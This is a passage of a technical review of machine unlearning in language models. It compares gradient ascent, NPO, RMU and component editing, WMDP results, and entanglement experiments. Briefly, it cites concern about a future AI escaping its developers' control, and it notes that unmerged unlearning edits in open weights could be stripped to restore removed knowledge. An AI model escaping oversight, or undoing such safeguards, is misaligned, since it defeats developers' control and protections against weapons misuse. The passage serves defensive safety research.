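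Bogen and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the user might have found the missing detail with an ordinary search engine. If so, the model added little, and a developer need not worry much about leaving such details in. The knowledge most worth deleting would be what an attacker cannot easily find or work out, which is much less than "everything that could help".

The main reason to think that the dangerous part of biology may be separable is that it may be narrow. Most of biology is harmless and widely taught. A bioterrorist may find a model useful only for specialist knowledge, such as how to make a certain change to a certain pathogen and what to do when the procedure fails. Few legitimate users ever need this knowledge, and a model without it could still explain how vaccines work, teach genetics and help a hospital interpret its test results.

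The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger (2024) is hopeful for a related reason. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, he argues that a model that had truly lost some subjects, such as biology ("in particular virology"), would find them very hard to rediscover from scratch. He would also delete known classes of software vulnerability and known strategies of persuasion, although he thinks a model could probably rediscover these given enough time to think. His main concern is a future AI that tries to escape its developers' control, so he can accept losing a lot of harmless knowledge too. A company that uses an AI to write software doesn't need it to know biology, so it doesn't matter if the deletion removes knowledge of vaccines along with pathogens. But the users of a public chatbot may need that knowledge.

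Roger suggests that a developer could train one model and derive variants from it that have or lack certain sets of information, with exceptions for models that do defensive cybersecurity work. No single boundary would then have to suit everybody. Barez and colleagues doubt that this kind of knowledge divides cleanly, and similarly conclude that access to it has to depend on context, because security professionals need details that would be dangerous elsewhere. A company with a closed model could therefore avoid much of the dispute by giving a version with more knowledge to a virologist whose identity it has checked, but this does not work for open-weight models.

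Even Roger thinks deletion is useless in some cases. Students of computer security practise in "capture-the-flag" contests, where they break into systems set up for the purpose. A model has to know the techniques to help them, and it can then help criminals with the same techniques. The only difference is the user's intention, which is very difficult to determine and isn't knowledge in the model. He adds that deletion also can't stop a model from working out forbidden information for itself.

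Bogen and colleagues make a more general comparison with what the computer scientist Ed Felten calls the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". This is the belief that one could build a computer that does everything except some forbidden task. They note that a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it can't do much besides make toast. The comparison is a good argument against anyone who promises that a general-purpose model will be perfectly safe. It is weaker against the more modest claim that deletion might make misuse considerably harder. A computer will run any program, and users can usually get the program from someone else. But if a model lacks specialist knowledge of pathogens, few people are able to supply it.

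The answer probably varies from field to field. Computer security looks least promising, because attackers and defenders study the same flaws. The case for a separate specialist layer is stronger in biology, where most people who use a model have no reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Researchers can check this by making a model unlearn one subject and testing it on all the others. If the subject is separate, only its score should fall.

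### Whether skills rest on facts

Roger suggests that skills, which have so far looked like the hardest things to delete, may not be so different from facts. Writing a Python program requires knowledge of the language's syntax, such as where colons and brackets go. Writing a recursive function, which solves a problem by calling itself on smaller versions of it, requires knowledge of certain patterns. He argues that a developer could use unlearning to remove this knowledge in the same way as things that are "more clearly 'facts'". The model would then lose the skill, even though nobody had defined or located it as a whole.

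If he is right, the specification argument is also weaker. Suppose a skill requires every one of several pieces of knowledge, K₁ to Kₙ. Then the developer can remove the skill without a complete description of it, by deleting a single Kᵢ, which may be short enough to write on a page.

The difficulty is finding a suitable Kᵢ. It has to be necessary for the skill, or the model will manage in some other way. The model must also be unable to work it out again. Roger limits his example to the models of October 2024, when he was writing, which he thought could not rederive recursion from scratch. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so this condition is likely to hold for fewer skills now. Finally, the model must not need Kᵢ for other purposes. Python's syntax is fairly specific to Python, but most programming languages use recursion, so deleting it would make the model worse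 at programming in all of them.

Proud and Fram tried to delete Perl, which also has its own syntax, and could not do so cleanly. This is close to a direct test of Roger's idea, but the failure counts more against the methods than against the idea, since a better method might succeed and programming languages are unusually similar to one another. Still, it suggests that a skill can be hard to delete even when we can identify knowledge it depends on.

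Roger and Aghyad Deeb tested whether unlearning had removed facts from a model's weights. One of their sets of questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. They retrained the model on some of the facts and then asked about others, so learning one fact must not help with the next. They therefore left out questions that called for skill, because practice on one could help with another. As a result, the weapons part of their experiment tested only facts, and the claim about skills remains a conjecture.

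One reader replied to Roger's post that facts and skills may use different machinery inside a model, citing a study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which tries to work out how models compute their answers. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) examined how a small open model called Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The study used 1,500 athletes and prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "basketball". Because many people are called Michael or Jordan, the model has to combine the two names before it can look up the sport.

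A model of this kind processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Nanda and colleagues found that the early layers combine the parts of the name into a representation of the person, from which one can read off attributes such as the sport. But this lookup involved several layers, and the team could not trace it to particular neurons, the small units that make up a layer. They also found no intermediate steps that made sense to a human. Their best guess is that there is little more to find, because the layers act as a large lookup table. A model needs to learn a general procedure only once, but there are always more facts to learn, so it benefits from storing them as densely as possible.

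This complicates the usual view that facts are the easy case. Barez and colleagues write that knowledge is typically "localized", while capabilities are distributed through the model's weights. That may be true of the training data, where a single sentence can contain a fact, but it doesn't fit the DeepMind team's finding that recalling even one athlete's sport depended on several layers of the model. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that when a model completes a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", it adds together contributions from several independent mechanisms that work in qualitatively different ways. If a developer disabled one of them, the others might still be enough to produce "Italy".

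The reader who raised the objection concluded that skills could turn out to be easier to delete than facts. If researchers can find and understand the circuit behind a skill, the group of connected parts that carries it out, they can edit it directly, and they have done so in a few cases. All such attempts have failed on the circuits for large collections of more or less random facts, which may be inherently hard to interpret. But researchers would first have to find the right circuit for a skill, and an ability as broad as planning a biological attack may have no single circuit. By contrast, a developer can try to delete a fact without knowing where it is, by training the model further on sentences that state it and then checking the model's answers.

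## How unlearning algorithms change a model

The simplest way to make a model forget a sentence is to reverse ordinary training, adjusting the model to make that sentence less likely. Other methods disrupt the model's internal activity when it processes text about a subject, or edit only certain components. Each method requires the developer to specify the target differently, so choosing one involves guessing what kind of thing the target is.

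### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training subtracts a multiple of the gradient from each weight. Gradient ascent adds it instead:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × gradient

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write this as a loss to minimise:

L_GA(θ) = average over (x, y) in F of log p_θ(y | x)

As before, θ is the model's weights and F is the forget set. Each example in F has a prompt x, such as "Susan's phone number is", and a continuation y, such as the digits. p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives y after x. The ordinary training loss is L_GA with a minus sign in front, so minimising L_GA makes the digits less and less probable.

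This can only roughly undo the original training, because later learning built on Susan's sentence. A more practical problem is that the method has no natural stopping point. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the program can always lower the loss by making the answer even less likely. The problem is worse because the corrections grow as the answer becomes less likely. For a simple classifier, they are proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability, so they are weak while the model still gives the answer confidently and reach full strength once the answer has gone. Since the same weights serve many purposes, these corrections also damage the model's other knowledge.

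Zhang and colleagues observed this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictitious authors and 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, make it unlearn some of them, and compare it with a model that never saw those authors. When the task was to forget two authors, gradient ascent came closest to matching the comparison model at the sixth step, then quickly got much worse. Too much gradient ascent makes a model produce gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call "catastrophic collapse". A developer could stop early, but the best step at which to stop varied between tasks, and the researchers found no pattern in it.

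The usual remedy is to add a second term, the retain loss:

L_retain(θ) = − average over (x, y) in R of log p_θ(y | x)

R is the retain set, so this is ordinary training on material the model should keep. It helps, but in the two-author task the combined method also peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed.

Barez and colleagues describe a related shortcut called the task vector. The developer trains a copy of the model further on F, notes how much each weight changed, and subtracts these changes from the original weights. This is easy to do, but the results depend heavily on the settings.

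### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues found a more stable loss by adapting a method for training chatbots. In direct preference optimization, developers show a model pairs of answers and make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Unlearning provides only rejected answers, so they dropped the other half of the formula. This left negative preference optimization (NPO):

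L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) × average over (x, y) in F of log(1 + (p_θ(y | x) / p₀(y | x))^β)

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the same continuation, and β is a positive constant. As p_θ approaches zero, the expression inside the logarithm approaches 1, so the loss approaches a floor of zero.

The corrections are those of gradient ascent, multiplied for each example by a weight

W = 2p_θ^β / (p_θ^β + p₀^β)

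At the start p_θ equals p₀, so W is 1. If β is 1, W falls to about 0.18 when the continuation is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. NPO therefore mostly stops training on an example once the model has forgotten it. With a very small β, W stays close to 1 and NPO is nearly the same as gradient ascent. For logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

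Their experiments on a language model with seven billion weights agreed with this. They counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test found no significant difference between the unlearned model's answers and those of a retrained one (a p-value above 0.05). When the task was to forget 5 percent of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10 percent, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's other abilities. With a heavier retain loss, it could make the model forget as many as 90 percent of the authors.

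The retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest the retain loss preserves grammar and the usual form of an answer while NPO deletes the details. The result resembles a retrained model, which answers questions about an author it doesn't know fluently but wrongly.

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular words after particular prompts, so they need the target as a list of statements. TOFU suits them well because its targets are fictional authors. The fine-tuning data contains everything the model learned about these authors, so the forget set F is complete. A subject like virology suits them less well, because any list of statements about it would be incomplete and the unlearning would have to generalise beyond the list.

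Even a single statement contains words that the model should keep using. In Susan's sentence only the name and the digits carry private information, and penalising "phone number is" mostly damages the model's English. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects the least predictable words in each passage, makes the model less likely to produce them, and trains it to keep its old predictions for the other words. On TOFU, with a one-billion-weight model, the average probability of the right answer fell to 0.055, compared with 0.294 for NPO, and the model also kept more of its general ability. SHRED needs no retain set, since the ordinary words in each passage serve the same purpose.

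### Representation misdirection

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to delete hazardous knowledge that nobody could list in full. Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the inside of the model rather than on its answers. At each layer, the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. RMU trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text become useless to the later layers, while those on other text stay as they were:

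L_forget(θ) = average over tokens t in F of ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain(θ) = average over tokens t in R of ‖h_θ(t) − h₀(t)‖²

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + α × L_retain(θ)

In these formulas, h_θ(t) is the list of activations for token t at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀(t) is the same list in the original model. The double bars with the exponent denote squared distance. The vector u has length 1 and points in a random direction that stays fixed during training. The constant c sets how large the activations on hazardous text should become, and α sets how much the retain loss counts. For Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, Li and colleagues used the seventh layer, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They changed weights only in that layer and the two before it.

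An earlier version of RMU pushed the activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Further experiments showed that the benefit came from making the activations larger, whatever their direction, so a random direction is good enough. The later layers have trouble processing such large values, which seems more like disrupting the model's use of knowledge than deleting it. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that enters when the model detects a harmful context, rather than from removal of the knowledge. If so, the early layers still have to recognise hazardous material to disrupt it.

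RMU needs a body of text about the target. For biology, Li and colleagues used the research papers that experts had drawn on to write the test questions, but not the questions themselves. For computer security, they collected passages from the software site GitHub, had another language model grade them, and kept only those with very detailed offensive security content. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia. They had also prepared harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better with a retain set quite unlike the target text, because training on similar texts could restore the unlearned knowledge.

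This assumes that the target is a subject the model can distinguish, from texts about it, from everything else. That assumption fits single facts poorly. In Hu and colleagues' tests on TOFU, RMU left the average probability of the right answer at 0.823. A question about one fictitious author presumably looks much like a question about another, so there is no separate subject to disrupt.

### Locating and editing components

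Another family of methods first looks for the parts of the model that matter most for the target. Barez and colleagues describe several. Some researchers have traced which neurons contribute most to answers containing private information and switched them off. Others have used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features, and altered the features connected with the unwanted knowledge. Others have retrained only the layers where the model seems to look up facts. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), originally a method for image classifiers, shrinks weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

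Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, give a version with an exact solution. In each of several middle layers they insert a matrix U, which multiplies the activations and at first leaves them unchanged. They then look for the edit E that, when added to U, minimises

‖(U + E)H_F + A_F‖² + λ‖E‖², with the condition that E = EN

H_F holds the activations on the forget set, one column per token. A_F holds activations that would make the model more confident in the answers it should forget. Because of the plus sign before A_F, the first term is smallest when the edited activations equal −A_F. The constant λ keeps the edit small. The matrix N keeps only directions in which activations on the retain set are close to zero, so the condition E = EN confines the edit to directions that matter little for retained knowledge. Once A_F is known, one calculation gives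 the best E, without further training.

If the activations on the forget set lie entirely in directions that the retain set uses, then NH_F = 0 and no edit that meets the condition changes them. The developer would then have to relax the condition and accept some damage to other knowledge.

Finding the right place to edit is still partly trial and error. Wang and colleagues used TOFU to compare edits to three blocks of six layers in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Editing layers 10 to 15 worked best. Editing layers 1 to 6 damaged the model and deleted the target poorly, while editing layers 18 to 23 did little damage but also deleted little. *Summing Up The Facts* found that a model recalls a single fact through several mechanisms, which is consistent with the useful location being a broad band of layers rather than a few neurons. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) instead uses a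 model's unsupported or unstable answers to find what it calls "compact intervention channels".

These methods must first locate a component to edit, using example texts. They assume that the target occupies a place, or a set of directions, that other knowledge mostly doesn't depend on. The form of the edit also matters for open-weight models. Wang and colleagues store their edit in separate matrices. Unless the developer merges these into the weights before release, anyone with the files could remove them and restore the original model.

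### The WMDP test

To test RMU, Li and colleagues needed questions about dangerous knowledge that they could safely publish. AI companies had such tests but kept them private. A group of academics and technical consultants therefore wrote WMDP for over $200,000. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry.

The experts first worked out how an attacker might use a language model. In biology, they traced the steps from having an idea for a weapon to designing, building and testing it, and in computer security, the stages of a cyberattack. They then wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, is close to or forms part of dangerous knowledge, without asking for the dangerous knowledge itself. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more checked the biology and chemistry questions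 for sensitive information, and lawyers reviewed the whole set under American export rules. The questions mostly concern offence, because deleting defensive knowledge such as laboratory safety would harm legitimate users.

WMDP is therefore a proxy, which is what the P stands for. Li and colleagues checked it against a private set of more hazardous biology questions and found that two models scored similarly on both sets, before and after unlearning with the earlier version of their method.

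To measure what the models kept, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects with roughly 14,000 questions, according to *ICCU* (2026). These were the 2024 results for RMU, in percent of questions answered correctly, where guessing gives 25:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
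| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The older methods did far worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. LLMU, which is based on gradient ascent, left the biology score at 59.5 and still cut MMLU to 44.7. SSD left biology at 50.2 and cut MMLU to 40.7. RMU's effect was also fairly specific. Li and colleagues did not use it to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, and Zephyr-7B's chemistry score stayed at 45.8.

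However, Zephyr-7B's scores fell sharply on two MMLU subjects, from 52.4 to 25.9 on virology and from 65.0 to 45.0 on computer security. The average hardly moved because these are only two of 57 subjects.

### What a score near chance shows

The fall from 64 to 31 percent is evidence that the model has changed. When it is asked these questions in this format, its choice among the four options now gives little information about the right answer. This has some value for a closed model, whose users see only outputs. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. The researchers concluded that RMU does not merely hide the knowledge, although in their own tests fine-tuning on the computer security texts restored the score.

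A model can score low on WMDP even though the knowledge is still in its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged, so they still hold everything the model learned. With this method, Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's computer security questions falls from 43.10 to 26.47, while its MMLU score falls from 58.90 to 58.05. Both results are slightly better than RMU's in 2024.

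A model can also score near chance because it has stopped working. In Wang and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent lowered Zephyr-7B's scores to about 25 percent on both parts of WMDP and 24 percent on MMLU, about what a model would get by always picking option A.

Chance may not even be the right goal. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 questions from the computer security part, of which human raters judged 20 not to be dangerous. A model that lost only the dangerous knowledge should still answer those 20 as well as before. For Gemma 2 9B, which started at 58 percent, the expected score after ideal removal would be

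(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30

A score well below 30 percent would then suggest that the model had lost harmless knowledge too. The paper's own method brought this model's score to 37 percent.

Hu and colleagues checked whether the computer security texts that researchers use as the forget set contain the answers to the questions. For 46.1 percent of the questions, a longer word from the right answer appears in the texts. Of five such matches they examined, only one reflected shared knowledge. In another, the matching word was "special", which appeared in a passage about something else. They estimate that the texts could teach a model the answers to roughly 10 to 15 percent of the questions. Five matches are a very small sample, but if the estimate is even roughly right, RMU's large effect must come from disrupting the model's handling of the whole field. That may suit a developer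 who wants to delete a field, but it also makes damage to neighbouring subjects harder to avoid.

Multiple-choice questions measure knowledge better than the ability to use it. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to build a weapon. They expect a model with a low score to lack the necessary knowledge, which is plausible only if nothing else explains the low score.

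### Results since 2024

Newer methods are hard to compare because researchers use different models, subjects and forget sets. *EvoMU* (2026), for example, uses the WMDP biology questions themselves as the forget set. A low score then shows that the model has lost the answers to those questions, but it may be weak evidence that the model has lost the rest of the subject.

The most useful comparison is by Wang and colleagues in November 2026, who ran all four families on Zephyr-7B. The last row gives results for the more compact of their two methods. Their version of MMLU focuses on subjects close to the target, so the last column is not comparable with the 2024 figures.

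| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU, mainly nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| NPO | 48.2 | 34.1 | 44.0 |
| RMU | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| Editing in unused directions | 35.8 | 33.1 | 49.3 |

Editing gives the best balance here, but it leaves the biology score well above chance and still lowers scores on nearby subjects by more than 11 points.

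These figures show little sign of a breakthrough since 2024. On the larger Yi-34B, Wang and colleagues' main method reduced the biology score from 75.3 to 45.2, while their own test of RMU reduced it only to 51.2. The best of the three results is still the 30.7 that Li and colleagues reported for RMU in 2024, on the same model, with the same starting score and almost the same MMLU result.

Results for NPO differ even more. Zhang and colleagues found that it passed their statistical test when forgetting 5 percent of the TOFU authors. Wang and colleagues found that it failed the same task on a similar model, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the methods they proposed failed too. These differences probably come from the settings, such as how long the unlearning runs and how much weight the retain loss gets. A published score for a method is therefore weak evidence of what the method did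 to a developer's own model.

### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

These results all concern knowledge, but developers may also want to delete a tendency, such as producing abusive language. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (May 2026), Atil, Gupta and Passonneau tested whether the same loss works for both. They used Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3, which are open models with seven or eight billion weights each.

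For dangerous knowledge, a modified version of RMU uses a loss that depends only on the direction of the activations, not their size, and adjusts α automatically during training. Applying the same loss to toxic language reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent.

They then designed another loss for toxicity. At several layers they trained a simple classifier to tell toxic from harmless text by the activations on the last token, which gave them a direction vᵢ for each layer i. The new forget loss is

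L_forget(θ) = average over toxic texts x of the sum over layers i of (hᵢ(x) · vᵢ)²

where hᵢ(x) is the list of activations on the last token of x at layer i. The product inside the brackets is zero when the activations have no component along the toxic direction, so minimising the loss removes that component at every chosen layer. They used nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model. Toxicity fell by 6 to 24 percent.

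They attribute this to toxicity having no single direction. The directions at different layers mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical, so an intervention at one layer misses much of what happens at the others.

Atil and colleagues judged forgetting and retained ability together by multiplying two scores, each between 0 and 1. One measures how little of the unwanted behaviour or knowledge remains, and the other how far the model scores above chance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For toxicity, the new loss raised the product from 0.34 to 0.43 on Llama, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 on the other three models. For dangerous knowledge, their modified RMU raised it from 0.28 to 0.43 on Mistral, and by less on Qwen and Olmo. On Llama the product was 0.00, which under this formula means that the model's MMLU score fell to about chance. Standard RMU achieved almost nothing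 on any model except Mistral.

The experiment is good evidence that a loss designed to remove knowledge can fail to reduce toxicity. It is weaker evidence about why, because the two losses differ in how many layers they cover as well as in what they target. In a further test on Llama, the toxicity loss also did little when it covered only one or two layers, so a version of RMU spread over nine layers might have reduced toxicity too. Until somebody tests that, a developer who has successfully unlearned weapons knowledge has no reason to expect the same method to work on abuse or manipulation.

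## Entanglement: why deleting a concept damages other knowledge

When Li and colleagues used RMU to delete hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, the model's score on ordinary virology questions fell to about chance. The usual explanation is entanglement, which means that the knowledge a developer wants to delete shares internal structure with knowledge the developer wants to keep. Both may rely on the same weights, produce similar activations or go through the same processing steps. A single fact, such as Susan's phone number, probably shares little structure with other knowledge, whereas virology is closely tied to immunology, genetics and medicine. Entanglement would therefore explain why concepts are harder to delete than facts, although some facts are badly entangled too.

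### What one step does to other knowledge

The cost is easiest to see with gradient ascent. Let g_f be the gradient of the model's loss on the forget set, and g_r the gradient of its loss on the retain set. Each is a list with one number per weight. A single ascent step of size η changes the weights by η g_f. For a small step, one can estimate the change in any loss by multiplying each weight's change by that loss's gradient and adding up the results, an operation called the dot product. So

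change in forget loss ≈ g_f · (η g_f) = η‖g_f‖²

change in retain loss ≈ g_r · (η g_f) = η(g_r · g_f)

The forget loss rises, as the developer intends. The effect on the retain loss depends on the dot product g_r · g_f. *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses this dot product to measure how hard an unlearning task is. If the two kinds of knowledge depend on different weights, it is close to zero and the retained knowledge hardly changes. If they depend on the same weights in the same way, it is large and positive, and the retained knowledge gets worse. It can also be negative, in which case unlearning improves the retained knowledge.

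As a hypothetical example, suppose both gradients have length 1, so that their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, and let η be 0.1. One step then raises the forget loss by 0.1. The same step raises the retain loss by only 0.005 if the cosine is 0.05, as it might be for an isolated fact, but by 0.08 if the cosine is 0.8, as it might be for two closely related subjects. In the second case, the model loses wanted knowledge almost as fast as unwanted knowledge.

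An obvious remedy is to remove the shared direction from the step before taking it. *MAAT* (2026) does this whenever the dot product is positive, by replacing g_f with

g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

(apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The idea comes from research on continual learning, where, as *GRU* (2025) explains, developers want a model to learn new tasks without getting worse at old ones. What remains of the step is at right angles to g_r, so to a first approximation it does no damage. But it also achieves less forgetting. With unit gradients, the forget loss now rises by η(1 − cosine²):

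| | Cosine 0.05 | Cosine 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step: forget loss | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Ordinary step: retain loss | +0.005 | +0.08 |
| Shared direction removed: forget loss | +0.0998 | +0.036 |
| Shared direction removed: retain loss | 0 | 0 |

Protection barely reduces forgetting for the isolated fact, but cuts it by nearly two thirds for the related subjects. The developer can compensate by taking longer steps, but the approximation gets worse as steps get longer, so damage becomes harder to rule out.

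Chen and colleagues worked out the exact limit. Let R be the longest step the developer is willing to take, and Q the increase in forget loss it demands from that step. With unit gradients, some damage to the retained knowledge is unavoidable whenever

cosine > √(1 − Q²/R²)

For a cosine of 0.8 and steps of length 0.1, the limit is Q = 0.06. Any method that requires more forgetting than this in a single step must damage the retained knowledge, whatever direction the step takes. If the forget and retain sets were identical, the cosine would be 1 and no forgetting would be possible without damage. Chen and colleagues point out that a developer can check this condition before unlearning starts. However, the condition covers only one small step, and they add that forgetting and retention may become harder to reconcile as unlearning continues.

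The retain gradient is also an average over the whole retain set. Suppose that 99 percent of the set is unrelated to the target and the other 1 percent is closely related to it, with a cosine of 0.8. An ordinary step would raise the loss on the related material by 0.08 but the average retain loss by only 0.0008. A developer who watched only the average would see almost none of the serious damage to the related subject.

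### Damage close to the target

There is good evidence that unlearning does the most damage to knowledge close to what is deleted. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that when gradient ascent is used to delete a data point from a simple linear model, the harm to any other point depends on how closely it aligns with the deleted one. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measures how close a language model's representation of each retained example is to its representations of the examples to be forgotten. The closer the retained example, the more the model's answer to it worsened after unlearning.

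How closely a model links two facts depends partly on their wording. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes tests in which a model with about a billion weights unlearned one simple fact. This also disrupted other facts, with a smaller effect of around 8 percent on more distant ones, but did not affect a generic sentence about a library being quiet. The unlearning carried over substantially, at about 50 percent, only to languages that used similar words, and weakly to Russian and Portuguese. A model can therefore lose an English fact that nobody wanted to delete while keeping the target fact in Russian.

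Developers can protect related knowledge by adding it to the retain set. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) did this for facts from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. For each target fact, they trained the model to keep its answers about ten closely related facts. Afterwards, Llama 3 8B failed every direct question about the target facts, while its score on other facts about the same subjects fell only from 0.728 to 0.698.

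This is a good result for single facts, but the test avoided the most entangled cases. To make the test fair, Dahal and colleagues chose retained facts with no short chain of links to the target. For example, if the model had to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, they might check that it still knew his place of birth, but not anything about where he received awards. A developer who wants to delete a concept can't leave out closely related facts, since users often need them. The developer would also have to identify all of these facts in advance, which is the specification problem again, this time for the retain set.

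Sharing among the targets themselves can also help the developer. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that before unlearning, a model more easily recalls facts that are strongly connected to other facts. After unlearning with gradient ascent, those facts are the least likely to survive. The proposed explanation is that each ascent step on one target also changes the weights that support the others. The ideal concept for unlearning would therefore have parts that are closely tied to each other and loosely tied to everything else. The Harry Potter universe may be a little like this, but chemistry surely has too many ties to other knowledge.

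### Six models with different degrees of separation

This evidence is consistent with entanglement causing the damage but doesn't prove it. Closely related subjects may differ from distant ones in other ways, such as how often they appear in the training data. To isolate the effect of entanglement, researchers would need to compare models that contain the same knowledge but store it with different amounts of overlap.

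Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, built such a set. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia's topic labels to divide the articles into three groups. Biology articles, about 3.7 percent of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment were used to measure spillover into neighbouring subjects. The remaining articles, on subjects such as geography, history and culture, were the retain set.

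The experiment varied the entanglement using selective gradient masking, a training technique that steers what a model learns from chosen articles into a small reserved part of the network. One of the six models trained normally throughout. Four switched to the technique for the last 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of training, and the sixth used it from the start.

To check that this had worked, they recorded the activations in the model's last layer for a sample of articles from each group and used three statistical measures of how far apart the groups were. On all three, biology moved further from the other subjects as the technique was used more. The largest change came between 40 and 60 percent, so the six models fell roughly into an entangled group and a separated group. The distance between the retain set and the neighbouring subjects also grew, but only about a quarter to a third as much.

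Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to each model: weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularization, and RMU. Weighted gradient ascent combines gradient ascent with a retain loss and concentrates on words the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization trains the model on the retain set while pushing its weights as far as possible from their starting values. They tried four to six settings of each method, with five runs per setting. None of the methods used information about how the models differed.

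They compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token in a biology article had fallen by about a third. The table gives the damage to the normally trained model as a multiple of the damage to the most separated models.

| Method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
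| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 times, with overlapping error ranges | same order of models, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the most convincing result. The normally trained model suffered the most damage at every level of forgetting, and the six models split into the same two groups as in the entanglement measurements. The RMU result is less convincing. RMU did only about a hundredth as much damage as weight divergence regularization, so even a fourfold difference was small. The model that used the technique for 20 percent of its training was also out of order, doing about as well as the separated group.

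The data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so the differences must come from the models themselves. Entanglement is the obvious candidate, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change it alone, since altering the training may have changed other properties too. For example, the technique gathers biology into a small part of the network as well as separating it from other subjects, and a compact target might be easier to disrupt whether or not it is entangled with those subjects. Still, this is the best evidence so far that the damage unlearning does depends on a model's internal structure as well as the choice of algorithm.

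### Whether the result holds for large models

A model with 254 million weights is tiny by current standards. Zephyr-7B is nearly 30 times as large, and leading models are far larger still. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at a larger scale, which would require training several large models from scratch.

The gradient argument applies to a model of any size, so if two subjects have strongly aligned gradients in a large model, ascent on one will damage the other. But the degree of alignment could change with size. A larger model has more capacity, so it might store virology and immunology more separately than a small one, which has to reuse the same weights for many purposes. On the other hand, larger models are better at finding what different subjects have in common. A model that understands how proteins bind to cells presumably uses that understanding for both vaccines and viruses,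 and this sharing is a large part of what makes it useful.

The experiment was also limited to measuring how well small models predicted the text of encyclopedia articles. It did not test whether they could answer questions or solve problems in biology, which is closer to what policymakers care about. A skill that combines knowledge from several subjects may be more entangled with other knowledge than the articles that describe it.

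So the direction of the effect probably carries over to large models, but there is no good reason to expect the same factor of four. Without waiting for a larger experiment, a developer can estimate how much the first steps of unlearning would damage each neighbouring subject by computing the dot product of the gradients in its own model, separately for each subject.

### Facts that share a passage

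Single facts can be harder to delete than they have seemed so far, because people rarely write down one fact at a time. A newspaper profile of Susan might give her job, home town and children's names in one paragraph, and she might want to remove only the names from a model.

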